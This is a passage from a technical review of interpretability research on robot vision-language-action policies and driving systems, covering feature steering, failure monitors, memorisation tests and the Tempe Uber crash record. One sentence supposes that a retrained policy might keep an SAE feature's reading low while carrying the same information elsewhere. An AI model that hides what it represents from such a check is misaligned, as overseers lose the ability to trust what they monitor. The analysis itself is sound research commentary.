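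Amplifying a feature sometimes changed how the robot did a task without making it fail. In one task, amplifying an action-expert feature by half made the robot lift the bowl 6.1 centimetres higher, and all 30 rollouts succeeded. In another task, a second feature added 7.2 centimetres, and all 20 rollouts succeeded. The first feature came from the random group, so the event ranking had not helped to find it. Each was the best of the six features tried on its task.

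In a follow-up with new SAEs and starting positions, amplifying the feature that Jin and colleagues had selected in advance raised the bowl only 0.9 centimetres higher. Amplifying a random feature lowered the bowl, so the difference between the two was 2.2 centimetres. Another preselected feature raised a milk carton no higher than a random one did. When the robot was given an unrelated instruction, amplifying the bowl feature did not make it lift the bowl higher. The feature can adjust a lift that is already under way, but there is no evidence that it can start one.

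Jin and colleagues also tried weakening features on a real arm that had to approach red or yellow chips. In the last layer of the action expert, stronger suppression left the hand further from the chips named in the instruction. Results in the earlier layers were noisier. The researchers kept the changes small because, in simulation, success collapsed within a narrow range of α, and going slightly too far could make a real arm swing dangerously.

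### Features with several dimensions

The position of a robot's hand takes three numbers to describe, but an SAE feature has only one. The 2026 study *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* therefore groups numbers into blocks that switch on and off together. The activation vector becomes a sum over blocks *g*:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_g z_g D_g$$

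With blocks of three, $z_g$ contains three numbers and $D_g$ contains three directions. The length of $z_g$ gives the feature's strength, and its position within the block can give a location. The study trained both types on the same 52 million activations, mostly from the VLA MolmoAct2.

The steering test used two objects at opposite ends of a table. The instruction named one, and an automated search looked for the smallest set of features that, when altered, would redirect the planned movement towards the other. The study then tested these features on 52 new combinations of scene and instruction, with six noise samples each. "Recovery" is the share of the full activation-patching effect that the selected features reproduced.

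| Place in the model | Blocks needed | Recovery with blocks | SAE features needed | Recovery with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun in the instruction (layer 3) | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Image (layer 7) | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Position used for the action (layer 23) | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks may be easier to interpret than SAE features because there are fewer of them to examine, but each block contains three numbers. At the image layer, the search therefore changed about 61 numbers with blocks and only 36 with the SAE, which also had higher recovery. The test was open-loop because it scored only the first planned chunk of movements.

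The study also used a block to trace a behaviour to its training data. It linked a feature for recovering from a failed attempt to fewer than 1.4% of the training tokens in DROID. Leaving these tokens out of training removed the behaviour, which is evidence that it came from them.

### Detecting and explaining a failure

Features can also be used to monitor a policy without changing it. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) present such a monitor, MIND, in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. They start from a fixed list of statements about the scene and the robot's next action, such as "bowl grasped" or "gripper closing next". They name a feature after one of these statements only if the statement is true almost every time the feature is active, and the feature is active in enough of the cases where the statement is true. For example, if a feature is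 active in 200 frames and the gripper closes next in 190 of them, its precision is 95%. If the gripper closes next in 400 frames in total, its recall is 47.5%. The name must then pass the same test on new episodes.

Ahmed and colleagues also clamped features named after movements while OpenVLA controlled the simulated robot. For 12 of 14 such names, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Random features clamped with equal strength did not steer the arm. This is clearer evidence that a feature's name is accurate than a drop in success, because the name predicted the direction of the movement. However, the clamp holds the feature at a high value, so the result may not reflect its role at ordinary strength.

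Ahmed and colleagues dispute Swann and colleagues' conclusion that most features are memorised. They attribute this result to averaging all activations of a time step before training the SAE, and they find many general features when they process each token separately. But the two groups also define "general" differently, and most features could still be memorised even if many are general.

The monitor records whether each named feature is on, how often it was on over three recent periods, and how often it switched. A linear model turns these numbers $z_{t,j}$ into a failure score $s_t$. The difference from a reference score $\bar s$ splits exactly into one term per number:

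$$s_t - \bar{s} = \sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j} - \bar{z}_j)$$

The largest terms identify the features that set off an alarm, and a language model describes them in words. For instance, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near bowl" is not, the monitor reports that the robot decided to close its gripper too early. This breakdown into terms accurately explains why the alarm went off, but showing that the same features caused the robot to fail requires an intervention.

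On π0.5, the monitor's AUROC was 0.991, meaning that a randomly chosen failing case had a 99.1% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen successful one. A monitor using the original activations reached 0.988 but raised twice as many false alarms. Naming the features therefore made the monitor easier to interpret without making it less accurate. Both monitors use the network's internals, so this comparison cannot show that a monitor needs them.

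A simpler monitor could measure output uncertainty, for example by generating several action chunks from different noise and checking how much they differ. It would probably detect a policy that wavers between two objects, but it could miss one that closes its gripper short of the bowl every time, because all the chunks would be similar. MIND's named features might catch this second failure, and a fair comparison would include separate results for it. The section on safety cases covers monitors that do not look inside the network.

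An AUROC also doesn't measure how early an alarm comes. In MIND's training data, a failed attempt counts as failing only from the moment the robot last drops the object or misses a stage that a set share of successful attempts had reached by then, whichever comes first. The alarm therefore learns to recognise failures that are already under way. This may be early enough to stop a robot from carrying on with an empty gripper, but too late to save a glass it has dropped.

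### When a feature only identifies the scene

A feature can predict failure without indicating what is going wrong. Suppose a robot fails 80 of 100 attempts in one kitchen and 20 of 100 in another, and a feature is active only in the first kitchen. Used as an alarm, the feature flags 80% of the failures and 20% of the successes, for an AUROC of 0.8. Within either kitchen, it is no better than chance. It would go off before the robot had moved, and in a third kitchen it might be useless. This is a realistic risk because most of the features Swann and colleagues found were tied to particular episodes or scenes.

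As a partial check on OpenVLA, Jin and colleagues trained simple models on different inputs to predict whether a rollout succeeded. The table shows each model's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Task group | SAE features | Original activations | Identity of the task only |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 0.794 | 0.976 | 0.550 |
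| LIBERO-Object | 0.926 | 0.942 | 0.636 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 0.837 | 0.896 | 0.627 |
| LIBERO-10 | 0.791 | 0.893 | 0.538 |

Knowing the task helped only a little, so the activations contain more than the task's identity. But the starting positions of objects vary within a task, and some may be harder than others. Jin and colleagues also averaged the activations over the whole rollout, including the time after something had gone wrong, so the high accuracies don't show that the activations can give early warning of a failure. The SAE features did worse than the original activations in every group, unlike in Ahmed and colleagues' test, perhaps because this SAE lost information that OpenVLA needs.

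MIND's feature names must also hold for new starting positions and on an unseen task, so a name is unlikely to stand for just one scene. This requirement does more to make the names reliable than the alarm, because the linear model can still give weight to a correctly named feature that happens to be common in difficult scenes.

A decisive test of a failure alarm would keep the scene fixed. A flow-matching policy such as π0.5 can start from the same position many times with different noise, and from difficult positions some attempts will succeed and others will fail. A feature that only identifies the scene has the same value at the start of every attempt, so it cannot predict which ones will fail. If an alarm still separates failures from successes before the object slips or the gripper misses it, the alarm is responding to something about the individual attempt.

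### Removing features linked to "state hallucination"

In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used features to retrain a policy. They define state hallucination as acting as though the robot had reached a state it has not reached. For example, the gripper closes in empty space, moves to the destination and opens. Their definition excludes grasps in which the object slips.

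They looked for features that are more active in these failures than in other rollouts. For each feature, they took its highest activation in every rollout and averaged it over failures with hallucination ($m_{HF}$), other failures ($m_{NF}$) and successes without hallucination ($m_{CS}$):

$$s = m_{HF} - \tfrac{1}{2}(m_{CS} + m_{NF})$$

For example, averages of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 give a score of 0.6. Including the other failures helps exclude features that respond to difficult scenes in general. But a feature for poor lighting would still score highly if poor lighting leads to hallucination much more often than to other failures. Lee and colleagues' examples are more convincing than the score alone because the feature rises around the empty grasp rather than staying high throughout the rollout.

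They then retrained the policy to lower the features linked to hallucination and raise those linked to success. Across OpenVLA and π0.5, in simulation and on a real Franka arm, the hallucination rate fell by 21.7 percentage points on average and task success rose by 22.1. The policies lost 11% of the behaviours that had succeeded before, so a manufacturer would have to retest every task after such a repair, including those the robot could already do.

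Retraining changes many weights, so the improvement does not prove that the selected features caused the failures. The policy also learns from extra examples of success and failure. Retraining with randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain comes from those examples. The policy might also learn to keep the SAE's reading low while representing the same information in another direction.

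"Hallucination" is defined only by behaviour, so a policy that plays back a learned sequence without checking the gripper would meet the definition, even though the word suggests that the policy represents a grasp that never happened. Named features like those in MIND could help tell these two cases apart. If "bowl grasped" is active while the bowl is still on the table, the policy represents a false state. If the feature stays off while the arm moves on to the plate, the movement apparently did not depend on whether the grasp had succeeded.

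## Whether a robot policy represents the task or replays a motion

A robot that carries an empty gripper to the plate may be replaying a movement it learned in training. A robot that succeeds may be doing the same, because a memorised movement works as long as every object is where it was in the training recordings. Suppose a robot has learned to pick up a bowl, and someone moves the bowl 5 centimetres to the left. If the policy represents the task, it locates the bowl in the camera images and moves the hand 5 centimetres further left. If it replays a motion, it matches the scene to a memorised movement and closes the gripper where the bowl used to be.

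To decide between these hypotheses, researchers have to check where the hand went and not only whether the grasp failed, because a policy that looks for the bowl but misjudges its position also fails. A policy might also fall between the two hypotheses. For example, it might recall short pieces of movement but choose each one from the latest image, or blend two memorised movements when the bowl is between two familiar positions.

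### What happens when objects move

Standard LIBERO scores are weak evidence of whether a policy represents the task or replays a motion, because the test tasks are the training tasks with slight changes in the objects' positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) moved the objects further, and policies that succeed in over 90% of standard rollouts mostly failed. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded, and π0.5 succeeded in at most 38% of rollouts on any group of tasks.

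The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units, and π0.5's did at roughly 0.4. The paper does not state the unit, but if it is metres, these policies tolerate more than a few centimetres. Grant and colleagues, however, describe a policy that made the robot drop the soup outside the basket when they moved the basket only 5 centimetres.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the hand moved towards the object's old position. When they removed a bottle of salad dressing, the robot still closed its gripper where the bottle normally stood. When they put a can of soup there instead, the robot took the can. The empty grasp is stronger evidence for replay, because a policy that reaches for any object it can find would also have taken the can. The paper presents these as illustrated examples and does not report how often each occurred.

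*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in percent for four of them.

| Policy | Unchanged | Camera moved | Robot's starting pose | Background | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 25.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 92.4 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 78.5 | 70.4 |
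| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 67.7 | 70.3 |

OpenVLA-OFT is a version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements. The layout column combines two changes with different effects. For π0 and several other policies, extra objects on the table made little difference, but moving the target lowered success considerably. The results for the starting pose also fit replay. LIBERO's commands are changes in the hand's position, so a robot that starts 10 centimetres too far left and replays the same commands ends up 10 centimetres too far left. However, an unfamiliar pose could also confuse a policy that locates objects.

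All of these policies need camera images, though they may use them only to select a movement to play back. Success fell almost to zero when every camera image was replaced with black. With only the wrist camera working, three policies still succeeded in 43.0%, 43.6% and 67.3% of rollouts.

Newer policies handle most of these changes better. *ΔWAM* (2026) presents a model that learns to predict the scene along with the movement, and reports that it achieved 87.8% success across LIBERO-Plus, 2.1 percentage points more than π0.5. The model reached 96.2% with altered starting poses, but the paper concludes that large rearrangements of the scene remain unsolved. π0.5 scores near the top of LIBERO-Plus but fails most rollouts in another robustness benchmark's position test, so an average over many kinds of change can hide a weakness to changes in position.

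### A lookup table of memorised actions

*Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested directly for memorised movements. A diffusion policy generates movements from noise in small steps, much as flow matching does. It often has over 100 million parameters but learns from only 50 to 200 demonstrations, so it has ample capacity to store them all.

The researchers trained one on 30 demonstrations of grasping a cup, each with the cup in a different place. They then compared each movement τ that the policy produced with the closest training movement $\tau_1$ and the second closest $\tau_2$:

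$$S = 1 - \frac{d(\tau, \tau_1)}{d(\tau_1, \tau_2)}$$

Here *d* is the average distance between two paths. If the two training paths are 10 centimetres apart and the new path is 1 centimetre from the closer one, the score is 0.9. An exact copy of a training path scores 1, and a path halfway between the two scores 0.5.

Scores were close to 1 throughout. When the cup stood between four training positions, the policy closely reproduced one of the four training movements instead of aiming between them. It even produced a training movement when a picture of a cat or dog replaced one camera's view. The score measures only recall, so a movement can score 1 and still miss the cup.

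He and colleagues then built a policy that is an explicit lookup table. A small network turns the current camera images into a vector, the policy finds the most similar vector from the training data, and the robot carries out the movement stored with it. On the 30 trained cup positions, this table and the diffusion policy both succeeded every time. The table took about 0.009 seconds per query and used 45.5 megabytes of memory, while the diffusion policy took 2.65 seconds and used 5.3 gigabytes. The table can also detect when no stored image is similar enough, so the robot can stop.

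Equal success on trained positions shows that recall is enough for those positions, but not that the diffusion policy works by recall. The similarity scores are better evidence for that. A robot that relies on recall can still react to changes, because it looks up a new piece of movement each time it finishes the last one. If the cup moves in the meantime, the next lookup can return a different piece.

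It is doubtful how far this applies to larger models. The 2026 version of the study, *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, adds two policies trained on the same data, ACT and GR00T. ACT blended training movements but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a VLA from Nvidia with extensive earlier training, also blended movements but performed well in unfamiliar scenes, where it mixed blending with recall, according to slides by He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026). A finding about a diffusion policy trained on 30 demonstrations therefore cannot be assumed to hold for π0.5.

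### Injecting one task's activations into another

Grant and colleagues tested whether the larger models replay motions. They used activation patching to copy activations from an entire successful rollout of task A into a rollout of task B in a different scene. They reasoned that a policy with a concept of its task would apply the concept from task A to the objects in the new scene, whereas one that replays coordinates would repeat the path from task A.

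In π0.5, they overwrote layers 16 and 17 of the action expert at all 50 positions of the action chunk and at every time step *t*. To measure the effect, they compared the direction of the resulting movement $a_t$ with the movements from normal rollouts of each task:

$$\Delta_t = \cos(a_t, a_t^A) - \cos(a_t, a_t^B)$$

The cosine is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the movement has a cosine of 0.8 with task A and 0.3 with task B, Δ is 0.5 and task A has prevailed. Values of Δ between −0.05 and 0.05 count as ties. The override rate is the share of cases, excluding ties, in which task A prevailed. All figures below except the number of episodes are percentages.

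| Policy | Episodes | Success on task B | Override rate, ties left out | Override rate, ties included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 1,968 | 2.6 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| X-VLA | 3,150 | 0.0 | 99.8 | 39.5 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1,079 | 5.0 | 96.4 | 77.9 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 270 | 0.0 | 57.0 | – |
| SmolVLA | 720 | 0.0 | 52.1 | 52.1 |

The tie band hardly affects π0.5, but 60% of X-VLA's steps fall inside it, so X-VLA's 99.8% describes only the other 40%. GR00T's rate also depends on the measure. Task A prevailed in only 6.7% of cases when the comparison used the hand's velocity instead of the commands.

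SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of two experiments. Injecting into its action expert gave 78.6%, and injecting into its vision-language part gave 25.6%. The π0.5 result should be compared with the 78.6%, because it also came from injecting into the action expert.

Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm, using a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. They told the robot to put a plush toy in a bowl and injected activations recorded while it stacked blocks, then swapped the two tasks.

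| Condition | Stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No injection | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random direction, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

In the eight remaining toy trials, the arm reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. The researchers then moved the recorded task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the recorded position and grasped whatever was there, if anything. They conclude that these policies contain motor programs tied to coordinates in the workspace, and that this explains the failures on LIBERO-PRO and LIBERO-Plus.

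### Why the result does not settle the question

The researchers overwrote layers 16 and 17, the last two of the 18 layers (numbered from 0) in π0.5's action expert. After layer 17, only a fixed conversion into movement commands remains. Any policy of this design would therefore repeat task A's movement after such a replacement, even if it located every object perfectly.

The flow-matching formula makes this exact. If all ten of the expert's outputs $v_k$ come from run A, but run B starts from its own noise $\varepsilon_B$, the result is

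$$\varepsilon_B + 0.1\sum_k v_k^A = A + (\varepsilon_B - \varepsilon_A)$$

where *A* is the recorded action chunk and $\varepsilon_A$ is the noise it started from. With the same starting noise, the last term vanishes and the robot receives exactly the recorded commands. Grant and colleagues confirmed this in simulation, and they reused the recorded noise on the real arm. (In the main simulated experiments they did not, so those movements contain a random error.)

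The 50 trials with a displaced object have the same limitation. The arm went to the old position because it received commands that the policy had computed for that position. Without the injection, the policy reached the displaced object when told to do the recorded task. The paper gives no count for this control, but the result suggests that the policy on this arm follows an object moved by 10 to 15 centimetres. Grant and colleagues accept that the fixed coordinates belong to the injected activations, which is a much narrower claim than that the policy itself replays coordinates.

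Training π0.5 on a tenth of the usual data did not change the override rate, which stayed at 54 of 54 rollouts. The paper presents this as evidence that the binding to coordinates does not depend on the amount of data. But the result also fits the reading that the injection determines the output, since the rate should then be near 100% for every version of the policy, whatever it has learned.

### What the controls rule out

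The trials without injection show that the arm would not have switched tasks anyway. The trials with random directions show that the policy does not simply fall back on a familiar movement after any strong disturbance. In 200 simulated rollouts with random directions, the override rate was 45.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance. The recorded content therefore matters, but it would matter whether the policy represents the task or replays a motion, because a random vector in the last layer does not correspond to any useful movement.

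A test with shuffled steps raises doubts about the override rate. When Grant and colleagues injected the recorded steps in random order, the rate fell only from 100% to 87.0%. A robot that receives its commands out of order is unlikely to perform the recorded task, so the rate apparently reflects the general direction of movement more than the exact path. They also compared whole paths, allowing for differences in speed, and found that π0.5 was closer to task A in 90.7% of rollouts on one group of tasks, but in only 45.8% of 24 rollouts on long tasks.

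In the pathway experiments on SmolVLA, injecting into the expert sent the hand to the wrong places, while injecting into the vision-language part tended to make the robot stall until time ran out. Grant and colleagues infer that the vision-language part selects the goal and the expert generates the movement. This is plausible, but the expert is closer to the output, so changes there would affect the movement more directly in any case.

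Their best evidence that the policy represents a goal comes from an experiment that did not modify the last layers. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler words and added a direction to layer 2 of π0.5's vision-language part. This direction was the average difference between activations with the true instruction and with the filler.

| Condition | Chosen task completed |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
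| Filler only | 12 of 150 |
| Filler plus the direction for the task | 113 of 150 |
| Filler plus a random direction | 6 of 150 |
| Filler plus the direction for another task | 2 of 150 |

Here the policy had to compute the movement from the current images, so the added direction worked as a goal. Similar edits restored the chosen task in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT. But the objects were still in their usual places, so the goal might only have selected a memorised movement.

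Combining the two experiments would be more informative. A researcher could add the goal direction with the bowl 5 centimetres from its usual place and record where the hand goes. Alternatively, they could record one rollout with the bowl on the left and one with it on the right, then copy activations from one to the other at successively earlier layers. If the hand still goes to the bowl's position in the source rollout after an early replacement, the policy has fixed the destination by that layer. If it goes to the visible bowl, the later layers still take the bowl's position from the images. Grant and colleagues have also not tested whether the coordinates are absolute or relative to the scene, which would require shifting the whole simulated world.

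### Whether the policy uses the instruction

A policy that represents its task should also respond to its instructions. Grant and colleagues varied the instructions and found that a linear probe could identify the type of prompt, such as correct, empty or negated, with over 99% accuracy from the late layers of every VLA they tested. This is weak evidence that the policies understand the instructions, because the prompt types differ in wording. A probe can detect the word "not" in the activations even if the policy has never learned what it means.

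π0.5 apparently has not. When the researchers told it not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 trials (96.7%). With the ordinary instruction, it succeeded in 26 of 30. A negated instruction was therefore no less effective than a normal one, and an operator could not rely on it to keep the robot from acting.

The policies do make some use of language. The table gives success rates in percent with the correct instruction and with no instruction. In LIBERO-Goal, the same scene allows ten different tasks, while in LIBERO-Object a policy can largely infer the task from the scene.

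| Policy | Goal, correct | Goal, empty | Object, correct | Object, empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 92.6 | 5.8 | 91.0 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 98.0 | 12.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| X-VLA | 94.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | 60.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 97.0 | 0.0 | 93.0 | 70.0 |

The instruction matters most when the images alone don't determine the task. OpenVLA-OFT's success on LIBERO-Object hardly changed when Fei and colleagues removed the instruction. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup in a familiar scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. Similarly, when Grant and colleagues changed only the object's name in π0.5's instruction, the hand's final position did not change significantly. The policy seems to use the instruction mainly as a cue for a task it was trained to do in that scene.

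Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, examined where π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 process the wording of an instruction. They altered the instruction at 10,000 moments from recorded LIBERO demonstrations in five ways: substituting synonyms, using more general words, reversing directions ("left" for "right"), naming objects that were not in the scene, and deleting the instruction. They then measured how much the activations at each layer of the action expert contributed to the change in the model's prediction error.

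Both models reacted strongly to deleted instructions and especially to reversed directions. Using synonyms or naming absent objects had much less effect, which fits the robot that took the soup when told to fetch salad dressing. In GR00T, the effects were concentrated in the early layers and followed the spacing of the layers that read from the vision-language part. In π0.5, they appeared in the earliest layers and some later ones. That agrees with Grant and colleagues' goal experiment, in which edits worked at layers 2 and 5 of the vision-language part after a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had failed.

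The map of layers is less certain for π0.5 than for GR00T. Wulff and Cangelosi mostly used a cheaper estimate based on gradients instead of activation patching. For GR00T, the estimate closely matched real patching on a sample of layers, with a correlation of 0.946. For π0.5, the correlation was 0.089, so the estimate was nearly useless as a guide to which layers mattered. (The paper also explains the sign of the effects in contradictory ways, which makes their size more informative than their direction.)

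This study and the prompt experiments measure different things. Wulff and Cangelosi tested open-loop and scored every prediction against the original demonstration, even after reversing the instruction. If "the left plate" becomes "the right plate", the error rises whether the policy correctly turns to the right-hand plate or merely becomes confused. The large increase in error shows that the word affects the movement. Testing whether the policy understood the word would require letting the robot act and recording which plate it goes to, with the plates in positions that were not in the training data.

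## Explanations built into the system

Nobody designed OpenVLA or π0.5 to be interpretable, so researchers have to use activations and interventions to work out what these policies do. A designer can instead build a system that produces explanations as it runs. The system might output the objects it has detected, use a controller small enough to read, or generate a written reason before it moves. An explanation of this kind is faithful only if the system uses it to produce the action.

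### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's software was modular. One step detected and classified objects, the next predicted their paths, and a motion planner steered and braked to avoid them. The software recorded the output of each step, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) could reconstruct the failure almost second by second. The table summarizes the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

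| Seconds before impact | Pedestrian classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Alternating between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
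| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects classified as "other" got no goal, so the software assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that the pedestrian was crossing the road.

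The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do because of concerns about false alarms. The car was still travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) just before it hit.

The record also makes it possible to calculate when a correct prediction would have let the car stop in time. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within these limits, a car travelling at 44.6 mph needs about 42 metres to stop. Judging by the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified the pedestrian as a bicycle, so it could still have stopped. By 1.2 seconds before impact, it was only about 22 metres away, which was too close to stop.

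These intermediate outputs faithfully explain why the car did not brake, because the motion planner worked from them. Uber could also see from them what to repair, and it changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes. But the timeline does not explain why the perception software kept changing the class. It is also only part of the NTSB's account of the crash. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road while distracted by a phone as the probable cause, and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

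### Outputs that a planner can bypass

An end-to-end planner can have similar outputs. Its developers may train it to output detected objects, the predicted paths of other road users or an occupancy map, which marks the parts of the surroundings that something occupies. Atakishiyev and colleagues list such auxiliary information among intrinsic explanations, the kind that is built into the model. Whether it explains the driving depends on how the outputs are connected. In a common arrangement, the auxiliary output *a* and the planned path *p* both come from the same activations *h*:

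$$a = A(h), \qquad p = P(h)$$

After training, an engineer could delete *A* and the car would drive exactly as before. The occupancy map could show a pedestrian in front of the car while *P* does not use the activations that represent the pedestrian. In that case, the map is no better as an explanation than a linear probe.

A planner can also be competitive without auxiliary outputs. *SimLingo* (Renz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a camera-only planner, trained without auxiliary labels, that scored 6.87 out of 100 in a competition in the driving simulator CARLA. A rival trained to output objects, depth, labelled images and a labelled bird's-eye-view map scored 5.18. The two planners also differed in other ways, so the result does not show that auxiliary training is harmful.

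Some planners receive the auxiliary output as an additional input, so that *p* = *P*(*h*, *a*), but they can still rely on *h* alone. An engineer can test for this by erasing the pedestrian from *a*, leaving *h* unchanged, and checking whether the car still brakes. If it does, the planner has bypassed the output. If the planner in the Tempe car had bypassed its auxiliary output, the car's record might have shown a correctly tracked pedestrian throughout, and investigators would still not have known why the car failed to brake.

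Removing the direct connection from *h* to the planner would make the outputs a faithful explanation again, but the planner would lose whatever the outputs leave out, such as whether a pedestrian is looking at the car.

### Controllers small enough to read

A decision tree controller applies a series of tests, such as whether the car ahead is closer than 20 metres, and ends with a command. The tests it applied explain the command faithfully because they determined it. But deeper trees quickly become too large to check. A tree with five levels of tests has up to 32 endpoints, and one with 15 levels has up to 32,768. An engineer could still follow a single decision through 15 tests, but could not review the whole tree.

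The tests in a decision tree must also refer to something a person can understand. A tree that tests the brightness of individual pixels explains nothing, so a neural network usually has to supply the distances and object classes first, which moves the part that is hard to interpret into perception. The Tempe software was divided in the same way. Its path-prediction rules were readable, but its classifications could not be explained from the record. Neural circuit policies have a similar division, in which an image network extracts features and a very small, sparsely connected network turns them into steering. An engineer can plot the activity of every neuron in the small network, but the features it receives have no names.

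A concept bottleneck gives the features names. The first part of the network, *g*, converts the input *x* into scores for concepts that people have chosen, and the second part, *f*, calculates the output from these scores:

$$\hat{y} = f(g(x))$$

In *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (2023), Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues built such a model with 643 concepts, each a short description of a traffic scene. They used CLIP, a network that converts images and sentences into comparable vectors, to score how well each description matches each camera frame. A second network used the sequence of scores to predict the steering angle or the distance to the car ahead. The table compares the model's average errors with those of ordinary networks on Comma2k19 (mostly highway driving) and nuScenes.

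| Model | Steering, Comma | Distance, Comma | Steering, nuScenes | Distance, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept scores | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| ResNet features | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| CLIP features | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| Vision transformer features | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

The concept model, which Echterhoff and colleagues call competitive, predicted distance better than several ordinary networks. But its steering error on the highway data was more than 20 times that of the best ones, and GapFormer had lower errors than the concept model in every column of the results table.

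The concepts also may not explain the predictions. The second network receives the car's past speeds, steering angles and distances as inputs that bypass the concepts. On a highway, the last steering angle is a good guess at the next one, so the network could make its predictions with little use of the concept scores.

The bottleneck is also wider than its input. CLIP's image vector has 512 numbers in this study, so the 643 concept scores calculated from it can preserve all its information. The second network could recombine these scores into quantities that no single concept describes. A one-minute recording has 240 frames and therefore 154,320 scores, too many for anyone to read. To find out whether a concept matters, an engineer would have to change its score and check whether the prediction changes, as with an SAE feature.

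### How driving models learn to state reasons

Some driving VLAs output a sentence about what the car should do and why, and then a path. The sentence is easy to read, but how far a passenger or investigator can trust it as the reason for the path depends partly on where the model learned its reasons.

Renz and colleagues' VLA, SimLingo, learned from a rule-based driver with access to the simulator's internal data. This driver sets its speed according to the object ahead that limits it, such as a red light or a slowing car. For each moment, software looked up that object and named it in a template sentence. These sentences therefore explain the rule-based driver's speed faithfully. SimLingo learned to imitate both the sentences and the driver's paths, so its own paths do not necessarily depend on its sentences.

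Renz and colleagues found that SimLingo's driving score was 85.07 with the commentary and 84.41 without it. This difference was smaller than the variation between training runs.

SimLingo's developers also tried to strengthen the link between words and movement. For a single image, they simulated several possible futures, each with its own instruction, such as speeding up or changing lanes. The image alone then no longer determines the right path, so the model has to use the words. Success at following such instructions rose from roughly a quarter to 73%, which is good evidence that SimLingo's path can depend on an instruction. But the model's own commentary normally agrees with the image, so the model can still choose a path without using that commentary.

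NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) trained on recorded human driving, for which no rules were available. A labeller first watched the two seconds before a driving decision and noted anything that might have caused it. The labeller then watched the next six seconds, chose the decision from a fixed list and wrote a sentence linking it to its causes. A language model labelled most of the 700,000 video segments in a similar way. Limiting the causes to the first two seconds keeps the labels from citing events that the driver could not have known about. The labels are still an observer's guess at the driver's reasons, made after seeing what the driver did.

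In use, Alpamayo-R1's action expert generates the path from the activations for the camera images, the car's past movement and the stated reason. Information about a pedestrian can therefore reach the path directly from the images, even if the reason does not mention the pedestrian.

### Why consistency is not enough

NVIDIA checks whether the model's reason and path agree. Software converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as gentle braking or steering left, and compares them with the behaviour described in the reason. The pair scores 1 if both speed and direction match and 0 otherwise. NVIDIA used this score as a reward in reinforcement learning, along with a language model's grade of the reason from 0 to 5. The table shows the results for a small version of the model, with 0.5 billion parameters.

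| Training | Grade of the reason | Consistency | Path error (m) | Close encounters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 | 6.9 |
| Reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 | 5.8 |
| Reward for reason and consistency | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 | 6.2 |
| With a safety reward as well | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 | 3.7 |

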